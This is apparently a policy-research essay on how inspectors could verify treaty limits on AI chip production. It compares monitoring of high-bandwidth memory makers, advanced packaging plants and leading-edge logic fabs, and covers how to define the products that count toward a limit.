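# Monitoring high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to verify limits on AI chip production

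## How an AI accelerator is made, from memory wafer to finished package

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. It contains one or more processor dies. A die is a single piece of silicon circuitry cut from a wafer. Almost every accelerator used for large-scale training also contains several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The processor and the memory usually come from different companies' factories, often in different countries, and a packaging plant then joins them.

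Researchers have drafted international agreements that would cap the production of accelerators or track each new one from the factory to the data center. No such agreement is in force. Any of them would need inspectors who could establish that nobody is making accelerators in secret. The inspectors could monitor the factories that make the processors, the memory makers and packaging plants, or both. Whether monitoring memory and packaging would work depends in large part on how an accelerator is made.

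One example of an AI accelerator is Rubin, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that NVIDIA describes in *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* (2026). It has two large compute dies and up to 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the current generation of high-bandwidth memory, in stacks 12 layers high. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts eight stacks, so each stack holds 36 gigabytes and each layer holds 3. Each layer is a die of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the ordinary working memory of computers. Most of the dies in a Rubin are therefore memory, with 96 DRAM dies and eight base dies beneath the stacks, compared with two compute dies and some small ones for input and output. Memory makes up about half of an AI chip's production cost, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

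### Why the processor needs memory beside it

Processor speed has grown much faster than memory speed. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that over two decades the peak computing speed of server hardware tripled every two years, while the bandwidth of DRAM (the rate at which data can move in and out of it) grew only 1.6 times every two years. Over twenty years, those rates multiply computing speed by about 59,000 and bandwidth by about 110. The computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994.

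Memory bandwidth routinely limits how fast language models run. To produce each new piece of text, the processor has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, along with a stored record of the conversation so far. NVIDIA lists Rubin's peak speed as 50 petaflops at four-bit precision, or 50 million billion operations a second, and its memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second. To run at that peak, the chip has to perform more than 2,000 operations on every byte it fetches. Serving a single user takes only about four operations per byte of weights, because a byte holds two four-bit weights and each is used in one multiplication and one addition. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users at once, so that each fetched weight is used in more operations, but the chip still has to fetch every user's conversation record separately.

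HBM achieves high bandwidth by placing memory right beside the processor and connecting the two with a great many short wires. Ordinary DRAM sits in its own chips and reaches the processor across the motherboard through fairly narrow channels. In the HBM4 standard from JEDEC, the industry's standards body, each stack has 2,048 data lines running at up to 8 gigabits a second each, or about 2 terabytes a second per stack. The standard allows stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 DRAM dies, each of 24 or 32 gigabits, so the largest stack holds 64 gigabytes. Rubin's 22 terabytes a second is spread over eight stacks, or 2.75 terabytes a second per stack, so NVIDIA and its suppliers run the lines well above the speed in the standard.

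The South Korean memory maker SK hynix produced the first HBM in 2013, and the first product to use it was an AMD gaming processor in 2015. NVIDIA put it into a data center chip the following year. AI Frontiers reported that by early 2026 every major maker of AI chips, including Huawei, used HBM.

### The logic die

NVIDIA designs Rubin's processor but owns no factory that could make it, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures it. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* (2025) reported that the first samples came from TSMC in Taiwan. SemiAnalysis says they were made on a 3-nanometer process, where "3-nanometer" is the name of a manufacturing generation.

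The plant is a logic fab. Its lithography machines print the pattern of transistors and wiring onto a silicon wafer layer by layer. Each exposure can cover only a limited area, called the reticle limit, which is a little over 800 square millimeters according to TSMC's published figures. Rubin has two compute dies, both at that limit, because NVIDIA wanted more processor than a single exposure can print.

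The logic fab produces a wafer of processors that have only small on-chip memories, and their main memory comes from elsewhere.

### From DRAM wafer to tested stack

SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM, starting with DRAM wafers in their memory fabs. These wafers go through much the same early steps as wafers for ordinary DRAM, but each die needs room for through-silicon vias (TSVs), which SK hynix defines as vertical connections that pass completely through a die so that another can sit on top of it. That leaves less room for memory. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* compares two SK hynix products and finds 0.296 gigabits per square millimeter in an ordinary DDR4 die and 0.16 in an HBM3 die, so the HBM3 die needs nearly twice as much silicon for the same capacity.

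SK hynix described its own process at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, according to ServeTheHome's live coverage, *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Machines etch holes into the silicon, fill them with copper and add metal wiring. They then thin the wafer, work on its back side and cut it into dies. The filled holes are called through-silicon vias (TSVs), and an HBM4 part has more than 20,000 of them. An and Zhao (2026) write in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, an article from the toolmaker Applied Materials, that the holes can be under 3 microns wide and more than ten times as deep. Electroplating fills the holes and also forms the microbumps, tiny metal beads that connect one die to the next.

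DRAM dies are thinned severely because the finished stack has a height limit. JEDEC allows 775 microns for HBM4, about the thickness of a single unthinned wafer, and all the DRAM dies and the base die must fit within that height. An and Zhao put today's HBM dies at roughly 1/25 of the thickness of conventional DRAM. Dies in a stack of 16 can be as thin as 20 microns, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Leads The Way To Defect-Free Bumps*. Silicon that thin bends, and a warped die may not make contact with the bumps on the next die.

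The memory maker then stacks the DRAM dies on a base die, which links them to the processor. For HBM4, SK hynix builds the base die with a foundry's logic process. The industry leaves the base die out when it calls a stack 12-high. TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found 13 dies in one such stack. To bond the layers, SK hynix uses mass reflow, heating the assembled dies until the solder on the bumps melts, and then fills the gaps with a molding compound. Samsung and Micron use thermocompression, pressing the dies together under heat with a film between them. All three are considering hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without bumps.

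Testing takes place throughout this process. In an older SK hynix presentation at Hot Chips, Tran showed that the company tested the base die as a logic chip, put the DRAM wafers through heat, cold and electrical stress, and repaired faulty cells where it could. It then stressed the finished stack and checked its speed. A stack that passes is called a "known good stacked die". The memory maker does this testing before shipping because a bad stack could otherwise end up in a costly package.

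The number of stacks that pass depends on yield, the share of units started that come out usable. Losses compound as a stack grows. If, for illustration, each added die has a 99 percent chance of going on without a fault, a 12-high stack succeeds about 89 percent of the time and a 16-high stack about 85 percent. At 95 percent per die, the 12-high figure drops to about 54 percent. A plant can therefore greatly increase its output with the same machines and number of wafers as its engineers improve the process.

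### Joining processor and memory

The wires between a processor and its memory stacks are too fine and too numerous for an ordinary circuit board, so a packaging plant mounts both side by side on an interposer, a thin layer whose dense wiring connects them. This side-by-side arrangement is called 2.5D and is the main form of advanced packaging. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), is the most used for AI accelerators.

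Chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) packaging is named for the order of its steps. First TSMC makes a wafer of interposers. In the chip-on-wafer step, machines bond the processor dies and the HBM stacks onto that wafer. In the wafer-on-substrate step, the plant attaches the interposer, with its dies and stacks, to a substrate, a larger base whose coarser contacts fit a circuit board. SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki* lists the last steps as encapsulation, testing and adding the parts that carry away heat. A server maker can then mount the finished accelerator on a board.

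TSMC's *CoWoS®* describes a silicon interposer, CoWoS-S, that reaches about 2,700 square millimeters. For anything larger, TSMC recommends either CoWoS-R, made of polymer and copper, or CoWoS-L, which embeds small silicon bridges in a molded layer. Rubin would exceed the CoWoS-S size, since its two compute dies at the reticle limit and eight HBM4 stacks of roughly 12.8 by 11 millimeters take up about 2,750 square millimeters, not counting the gaps between them.

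The companies that do this work are changing. Packaging was long done by OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies), which put finished dies into protective cases. Advanced packaging needs cleanrooms and tools much closer to those of a chip fab, as the hardware site AnandTech noted, and TSMC built that capacity early. DIGITIMES's *Chinese manufacturers to benefit from CoWoS-like structures and TSMC order surplus* described a division of labor in which TSMC made the processor wafer and the interposer and did the chip-on-wafer step, and an OSAT then did the substrate step. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) relays Korean press reports that TSMC has now decided to send much more of the chip-on-wafer work to companies such as ASE as well. The same article cites Taiwanese reports that ASE and SPIL, another OSAT, are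 building their own chip-on-wafer lines with backing from customers such as AMD, so that TSMC could send finished processor wafers straight to them for all of the packaging. These reports all rely on unnamed sources. If they are right, processors and memory will soon be joined in more plants, with more owners, than they were two years ago.

HBM is also added near the start of assembly, before the package has a substrate, whereas older computers got their memory near the end, when the machine was put together. ServeTheHome reports that SK hynix pointed this out because the later steps put stress on its stacks. For an inspector, this means the memory stops being a separate part at one identifiable step, in a packaging plant.

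### What an agreement would have to verify

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under Article VI of the draft, an international technical body would monitor the fabrication of HBM and logic chips, then their testing, packaging and assembly, to track every new AI chip until it is installed in a declared data center. AI chip production would stop where monitoring is not possible. The treaty's council could also cap yearly output so that no party could stockpile chips, withdraw, and race ahead.

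Whatever the limit, the parties need a way to confirm that none of them is making accelerators it hasn't reported. Declared production is the finished accelerators and components that a party has reported under the agreement. Undeclared production is anything it makes beyond that. Even a plant that inspectors visit every month could run extra wafers at night, or write off good stacks as scrap and send them elsewhere. Outsiders don't know exactly how many stacks should have failed, so a diverted batch can look like an honest loss in the plant's records.

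For declared plants, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes chain-of-custody records, in which firms document each transfer and storage of components. It also proposes using inspectors and cameras to check a fab's real capacity and look for unauthorized production. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals as a precedent. These show inspectors on their next visit whether anyone has moved or used nuclear material without declaring it.

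Other precedents are less applicable to chips. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle leaving a plant if it was large enough to carry a missile. They concede that chips are harder, since a chip's appearance reveals little about its function. Size is also a difficulty, because the HBM4 stacks for 100,000 Rubins would fill less than 90 liters if piled together without their trays.

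Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that if production is controlled so that every new chip enters a monitored facility, the search for hidden data centers has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. Without that control, the search never ends, and it gets harder as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. They expect that tracking new chips would be technically feasible today because so few companies make the essential parts, but they leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections.

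Memory and packaging matter here because every accelerator with HBM needs both. A party with a secret supply of processor dies would still need HBM stacks and a plant that could package them with the dies. However, some accelerators do not use HBM, and a party that already has stacks when the agreement begins can build accelerators for a while without making new memory.

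## Choosing where to monitor: memory, packaging and processor fabs compared

An inspectorate would have limited staff to send to three kinds of plant: logic fabs, memory fabs and packaging plants. The treaty drafts mostly provide for monitoring all three. In their notes on Article VI, Scher and colleagues suggest starting with every step from HBM and logic dies to server assembly, as well as the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns in leading-edge logic fabs.

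They think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. They estimate that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and they expect that only two or three plants can run the five-nanometer process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate HBM, and ASML makes every EUV machine. They conclude that this supply chain would be fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret, though they concede that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. If monitoring proved infeasible, the fallback would be a ban on all new AI chips, and someone would still have to check that the plants were making only other kinds of chip.

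Koopmanschap and Barten draw a stronger conclusion from the same concentration, arguing that the parties could halt production if tracking failed because there are only a handful of fabs, packaging facilities, HBM makers and EUV suppliers to shut. They write that TSMC's CoWoS packaging currently has no alternative at comparable scale or yield. They also think a secret fab for frontier AI chips is not feasible today because it would have to be so large and complex, but they do not make that argument separately for a secret packaging line.

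Their survey of eight proposals suggests that few people have considered inspecting memory makers or packaging plants. Six of the eight would track chip production and three would inspect chip fabs, but the survey has no category for visits to memory or packaging facilities. It lists a 2025 proposal by Baker and colleagues as including production tracking but not fab inspections, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, as including both. Harack and colleagues focus mainly on checking what data centers compute, but they also argue that strict governance of even one part of the AI value chain can be useful, which is the basic case for choosing one step and monitoring it well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking chips through their supply chain, which it calls "narrow and amenable to monitoring", over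 searching for secret data centers, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many scattered sites.

All of this rests on concentration, which differs a good deal between the three steps.

### Shortages and chokepoints

Inspectors need a chokepoint, meaning a production step for which other firms cannot readily build plants, because it limits the number of places where undeclared production could happen. Discussions of the AI supply chain often treat a shortage as proof of a chokepoint, but a shortage shows only that customers want more than the existing plants can make.

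Ordinary DRAM has more makers than HBM but had a more severe shortage. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) names five DRAM makers, plus some smaller ones, but only three makers of HBM. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while the number of bits shipped grew by only about 4 percent, according to 조, in *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성*. The average price per bit was therefore about four and a half times its level a year earlier. Revenue from DDR, the standard memory of PCs and servers, grew by 500 percent, while HBM revenue roughly doubled. A quarter earlier, HBM prices had fallen year on year, although the same three firms dominated the HBM market throughout. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) attributes the fall to cheaper HBM3E and delays to HBM4.

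All three steps were short of capacity by late 2026, so an inspectorate could not choose which one to watch by looking for a shortage. SK hynix says customers are requesting more than twice the HBM it can supply (조, *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다*). That ratio may overstate the gap, since buyers in a shortage often place the same order with several suppliers. TSMC's 3-nanometer, 2-nanometer and CoWoS packaging lines were all short of capacity in the third quarter (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Of these, packaging may be the tightest. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites reports, unconfirmed by TSMC, of price rises of up to 20 percent for CoWoS and 5 to 10 percent for advanced logic wafers. Testing is becoming a bottleneck too. Blackwell, NVIDIA's current generation, reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as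 its predecessor, Hopper, and the upcoming Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

An agreement that capped accelerator production might end these shortages almost at once. If the cap were below what the plants could make, some lines would stand idle, and a party planning undeclared production would need that spare capacity. Buyers are now waiting for nearly every memory stack and packaging slot, and a buyer whose delivery comes up short has a reason to complain. Inspectors could not count on such complaints under a cap.

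Shortages can also gradually weaken a chokepoint, because customers who cannot get what they need will pay other firms to learn the work. This is already happening in packaging.

### High-bandwidth memory

SK hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, by Counterpoint Research's rounded figures. A year earlier, their shares were 64, 15 and 21 percent. Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment firm Bernstein estimated Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein based its estimates on South Korean export statistics rather than company accounts, and 조 reports that most of the industry still expected SK hynix to come first.

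The contest between the three companies matters very little to an inspectorate, which would have to cover all of them whoever was ahead. A fourth producer would matter. Counterpoint Research's HBM table lists none, but the Chinese DRAM maker CXMT is an obvious candidate. It had 9 percent of the ordinary DRAM market in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

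Bernstein's method also shows roughly where the plants are. It used export figures from South Chungcheong province, where Samsung packages its HBM, and from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi, where SK hynix produces HBM. The two Korean companies accounted for more than four-fifths of HBM revenue in the second quarter, so inspectors could cover most of the world's supply in three neighboring provinces. Micron is an American company but also makes DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, so the location of its headquarters doesn't show where inspectors would have to go.

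New memory capacity is slow to build, and 조 reports that the next large memory fabs will start operating only in 2028. Existing plants can raise output sooner. SK hynix plans to bring its M15X plant in Cheongju to full capacity by the end of 2026, and it has raised its HBM4 yield across the whole process to the mid-60s percent. A rise in yield from 60 to 65 percent would give about 8 percent more usable stacks from the same number of starts.

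Memory makers can also switch lines between products. When SK hynix's HBM4 qualification slipped, the company moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM, according to a TrendForce analysis that 권 relays. If lines can be switched from DRAM to HBM as easily, the barrier to other firms making HBM must be the vias, thinning and stacking, and the experience needed to do them at a tolerable yield, rather than a shortage of DRAM wafers.

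Thirteen years after the first HBM, Counterpoint Research still lists only three suppliers, which is some evidence that this barrier is high. But HBM was a small market for most of that time, so other DRAM makers had little reason to enter it. The incentive is much larger now, so the next few years will be a better test.

### Advanced packaging

Estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity differ even for the current year. Tom's Hardware gives industry estimates of just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) relays a China Times report of more than 130,000 in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027. In July, Chen (2026) reported "market chatter" consistent with the lower 2027 figure in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports a plan for 260,000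 in 2028.

The two estimates for 2026 differ by about 24,000 wafers a month, though some of the gap may come from comparing an average over the year with capacity at the end of it. The gap is larger than the total monthly capacity DIGITIMES expects the packaging company Amkor to have at the end of 2027. Anyone verifying a production limit from press and analyst estimates could miss a plant with that much capacity, so inspectors would have to measure capacity inside the plants.

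TSMC dominates packaging, but its share is starting to slip. UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* cites a DIGITIMES forecast that 26 million high-end cloud AI accelerators will ship in 2027 and that TSMC will package 85.8 percent of them. Other packagers, some of them perhaps in China, would handle the remaining 3.7 million or so. An agreement that monitored only TSMC's packaging plants would miss those accelerators.

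Intel is the most direct rival. Its method, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate under the edges of neighboring dies, so it doesn't need a large interposer. According to the same forecast, Amazon will use EMIB-M for some of its Trainium 3 accelerators in the first half of 2027, and Google will use EMIB-T, which adds TSVs to the bridges, for its ninth-generation TPUs in the first half of 2028. Amazon and Google are two of the largest buyers of AI chips, so if they keep to those dates, packaging will have a serious second supplier within two years.

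The OSATs are growing even faster. DIGITIMES expects demand for CoWoS-like packaging at ASE and Amkor to reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026. By the end of that year ASE could handle 45,000 wafers a month and Amkor 20,000, together roughly 30 percent of TSMC's expected CoWoS capacity. Most of the growth comes from two server processors, AMD's Venice and NVIDIA's Vera, which are not AI accelerators. An inspectorate would still need to monitor those lines, because they join dies at high density, and a company that can package a large server processor this way has solved part of the problem of packaging an accelerator.

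Companies are also dividing up the work within a package. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, has agreed to make silicon interposers for CoWoS in the United States under a five-year, $2 billion contract. Production is due to ramp up in the first half of 2028. AsiaAI.FYI reports that NVIDIA and the large cloud companies are also turning to Amkor and the Taiwanese foundry UMC for capacity. An interposer is only one part of the package, as Tom's Hardware points out about the GlobalFoundries deal, so these contracts do not by themselves create an equivalent to CoWoS. They do make interposers easier to get for a firm that wants to assemble one.

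Packaging capacity is also quicker to add than memory or logic capacity. Tools used to arrive in three to six months and now take as long as eight, or seven to nine by Chen's estimate. Those waits are long for the industry, but a company that already has the cleanroom and the engineers can still add capacity in under a year.

### Logic fabs

TSMC's position in leading-edge logic is not changing in a comparable way. Samsung and Intel also make advanced logic, but NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* reports that C. C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told investors in October that all AI customers currently work with TSMC. Wei has an interest in saying this, but it is consistent with the 90 percent share that Scher and colleagues give.

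Their count of two or three plants is becoming outdated, however, because it refers to the 5-nanometer process and Rubin has already moved to 3 nanometers. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer work and building new fabs. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) gives start dates of early 2027 and early 2028 for two 3-nanometer fabs in Tainan and the third quarter of 2027 for a second fab in Arizona. A 3-nanometer fab in Japan is due in 2028, according to NOWnews. An inspectorate set up today would soon have more sites to visit, in three jurisdictions instead of mainly one. It would still deal with only one company, which is much easier than dealing with several.

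TSMC expects the second of the new Tainan fabs to begin production about a year and a half after Wei discussed it. A newcomer would probably take longer, because TSMC is the most experienced fab builder in the world and has a trained workforce nearby. A newcomer would also need EUV machines from ASML. No supplier has quite as much control over who can enter memory production or packaging.

It is hard to tell which of the chips made in a logic fab are AI processors. NVIDIA and Apple take most of TSMC's advanced capacity, so the company's leading-edge fabs make both AI processors and phone processors. Scher and colleagues say AI chips are easy to distinguish by their large HBM capacity and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, but a processor wafer has no HBM when it leaves the logic fab. An inspector there would have to rely on the circuits alone, either by examining the layout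 of the die or by trusting the design files.

HBM is far more specific to AI than the chips that processor fabs make, so an inspector at a memory plant would have fewer non-AI products to rule out. Advanced packaging used to have the same advantage but is losing it as server processors move onto CoWoS and similar lines.

### Comparing the three steps

The table leaves out Chinese producers.

| Measure | High-bandwidth memory | Advanced packaging | Leading-edge logic |
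|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Three | TSMC, with ASE, Amkor, Intel and others expanding | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind |
| Sites | Plants in three Korean provinces, plus Micron's | TSMC's plants, plus a growing number run by others | Two or three for 5 nm; four more TSMC fabs due by the end of 2028 |
| Largest share | SK hynix, 50% of revenue (Q2 2026) | TSMC, 85.8% of high-end cloud accelerators (2027 forecast) | TSMC, around 90% |
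| Main host countries | South Korea; also Taiwan and Japan | Taiwan; more in the United States from 2027 | Taiwan; more in the United States from 2027 and Japan from 2028 |
| Time to add capacity | Large new fabs from 2028; sooner through better yield or converted lines | Seven to nine months for tools | About 18 months for TSMC's next new fab |
| Spread to new suppliers | Little so far | Fast | Little; TSMC itself is moving abroad |

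The largest company's share is highest in logic, slightly lower in packaging and much lower in memory. That share is a poor guide to where to monitor, because an inspectorate needs to know how many companies it must cover to capture almost all production. For HBM the number is three, and it has held steady while the companies' shares have shifted. For logic it is also about three, though one company accounts for nearly all production. For packaging it is already higher and will probably keep rising through 2028.

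The location of the factories also affects how easily a treaty could cover them. Logic and packaging both depend on Taiwan, which could not simply sign a treaty because most governments do not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues propose copying an existing arrangement, under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. That might work, but China would have to agree to it, and Taiwan's chip factories matter far more than its reactors ever did. Most HBM comes from South Korea, which could join a treaty as an ordinary party.

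Packaging capacity is the quickest of the three to build. New memory and logic fabs both take well over a year, but memory makers can add HBM capacity sooner by converting ordinary DRAM lines, and logic makers have no option as quick. If conversion proves easy, the number of memory companies to watch would grow from three to at least five, and HBM would lose much of its advantage as a place to monitor.

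Of the three, packaging is therefore where monitoring can least rely on supplier concentration, even though it has been the best-known bottleneck of the AI boom. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, nothing yet matches CoWoS in scale. But an agreement would take time to negotiate and then have to last for years, and by 2028 Google and Amazon may both be shipping accelerators packaged entirely outside TSMC's plants.

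## Defining what is covered, including accelerators that do without HBM

Inspectors in a memory plant need a written test for which products count toward a limit, because the companies that make HBM also make ordinary DRAM and graphics memory. The agreement must also define the finished accelerators it covers. This is harder because some chips that run or train AI models contain no HBM.

### The American definition of HBM

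US export controls already include a test for HBM. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, restricted sales of HBM to China. The restriction covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, calculated by dividing the bandwidth of a stack or package by its area (BIS, 2024). BIS preferred density to plain bandwidth because a chip designer could otherwise stay under the limit by replacing each large stack with several small ones at little extra cost.

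Every HBM stack in production at the time had a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, and current ones are far above it. Micron's *A perspective shift from computation to cognition* gives HBM3E a bandwidth of more than 1,200 gigabytes per second per stack. Even if that stack were as large as an HBM4 stack, about 141 square millimeters, its density would be 8.5. HBM4 at the standard speed comes to about 14.5. The old HBM2 stacks, with 256 gigabytes per second on roughly 92 square millimeters, reach only 2.8. They fall under BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, which lets some stacks below 3.3 go to packaging plants in China on certain conditions.

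Graphics memory is well below the threshold. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card, gets 1,792 gigabytes per second from 16 memory chips, or 112 from each. Each chip's package measures about 168 square millimeters, so its bandwidth density is about 0.7 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Current HBM has more than ten times that density, so an agreement could set the threshold almost anywhere between the two without changing which products it covers.

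The definition applies whatever the maker calls the product. DRAM that departs from JEDEC's standards still counts if it is dense enough, so a party could not avoid the definition by building slightly unusual stacks. A stack also counts when it sits on a logic die that serves only as its interface.

Most of the gaps in the BIS rule come from how it treats packages. It exempts HBM that already shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing. According to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies exploited this exemption by loosely attaching Samsung stacks to very simple processors, and buyers in China could then separate the two. An agreement that counted stacks as they left the memory plant would not have this gap.

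Another gap arises because the rule divides bandwidth by the area of the whole package when a stack is inside one. One HBM3E stack of 1,200 gigabytes per second would therefore have a density below 2 in a package larger than 600 square millimeters, a square about 25 millimeters on a side. An agreement could avoid this by always using the area of the stack.

A treaty would also need to cover DRAM dies that have not yet been stacked. Bandwidth density is a property of a stack or package, so a definition based on it alone would miss wafers of DRAM dies with finished vias. A party could keep thousands of these wafers and stack them later. The definition should therefore include any DRAM die with the vias needed for stacking.

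### How much bandwidth training needs

Whether a chip can do without HBM depends on how many operations it performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Dividing its peak operations per second by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations per byte it needs to stay fully busy. The table's figures for the H200 and MI325X come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, and the rest come from the makers' published specifications. All are for 16-bit arithmetic. Cerebras's advertised peak may be well above what its chip reaches in ordinary dense calculations.

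| Chip | Memory type | Capacity (GB) | Peak (trillion operations/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | HBM3E | 141 | 989.5 | 4.8 | 206 |
| AMD MI325X | HBM3E | 256 | 1,300 | 6 | 217 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | Graphics (GDDR7) | 32 | 209.5 | 1.79 | 117 |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | Graphics (GDDR6X) | 24 | 165 | 1.01 | 164 |
| Groq, first generation | On-chip SRAM | 0.23 | 188 | 80 | 2.4 |
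| Cerebras WSE-3 | On-chip SRAM | 44 | 125,000 | 21,000 | 6 |

A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes 2n³ operations. At two bytes per number, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes, so the chip performs n/3 operations per byte. When n is 8,192, a plausible size for a large model, that is about 2,730 operations per byte. An H200 needs 1.1 milliseconds for the arithmetic and less than a tenth of a millisecond for the memory traffic, so memory bandwidth does not limit the speed of this multiplication.

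Generating text for one user is very different, because the chip multiplies each weight matrix by only one column of numbers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Rubin performs four operations per byte with four-bit weights, but an H200 using 16-bit weights performs only one, which is about half a percent of its peak. A model with 14 billion parameters (weights) takes up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits, and the chip has to read all of it for each token. An H200 can do that about 170 times a second, so it generates at most about 170 tokens a second, compared with 64 for an RTX 5090.

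During most training the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once and use each weight for all of them. In the matrix above, an H200 needs to process only about 220 tokens at once to reach its peak arithmetic speed. Training at 8,192 tokens would in theory need just 360 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, less than a tenth of what the H200 has. Real training needs more, because the chip cannot hold whole matrices close to its arithmetic units and has to fetch parts of them repeatedly. Some steps, such as updating the weights, also do little arithmetic per byte. Reinforcement learning is another exception, because the model learns from the scores of many answers it writes, and writing them requires as much bandwidth as other generation.

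The gaming cards in the table have more memory bandwidth relative to their computing speed than the H200 does, but their weakness in training is memory capacity. A training system has to store the weights, a correction for each weight (its gradient) and the running averages that the training method keeps. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) puts the total at about 20 bytes per parameter. For a model of 70 billion parameters, that is 1.4 terabytes, which would fill ten H200s or 44 RTX 5090s.

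When a model is split among 44 cards, they must pass intermediate results to each other throughout each step, and the links between them can easily become the bottleneck. The H200's links carry 900 gigabytes per second in total for both directions, while an RTX 4090 has to use a computer's ordinary expansion slot, which carries about 32 gigabytes per second each way. Slow links have little effect if every card holds a full copy of a small model, because the cards can then process many tokens between exchanges.

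### Designs that avoid HBM

SRAM (static random-access memory) sits on the processor die and is extremely fast, but it holds little data for its area. Groq's first chip has 230 megabytes, so a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per weight needs more than 300 chips to run. Training the same model entirely in SRAM would take about 6,000 chips. Groq sells its chips for running models, and on these numbers they are a poor choice for training.

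Cerebras gets around the shortage of on-chip memory capacity. Its processor takes up nearly a whole wafer and has 44 gigabytes of SRAM. For training, the weights stay in a separate memory unit and stream onto the wafer one layer at a time. This works because each weight serves many tokens, so it need not arrive very fast. In 2023 Cerebras released Cerebras-GPT, a family of language models with up to 13 billion parameters, trained on 16 of its earlier machines. TSMC makes the wafers, but they need neither HBM nor an interposer to connect it, so inspectors who visited only HBM makers and CoWoS lines would miss them.

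Graphics memory (GDDR) comes as separate chips soldered around the processor on a circuit board, so it needs no advanced packaging. Gaming cards use GDDR and have by far the best documented record of use in AI training of any hardware without HBM.

Low-power memory (LPDDR), developed for phones, offers a lot of capacity but little bandwidth. Qualcomm has announced an accelerator card with 768 gigabytes of it, aimed at running models. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a Chinese example, Axera's AX8860P, also for running models. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop computer, has 128 gigabytes of LPDDR5X at 273 gigabytes per second. At that bandwidth, it could generate fewer than ten tokens a second from the 14-billion-parameter model. Low bandwidth should slow training less. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) presents first training results on a similar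 machine from HP, but these are evidence only that small training jobs run on LPDDR.

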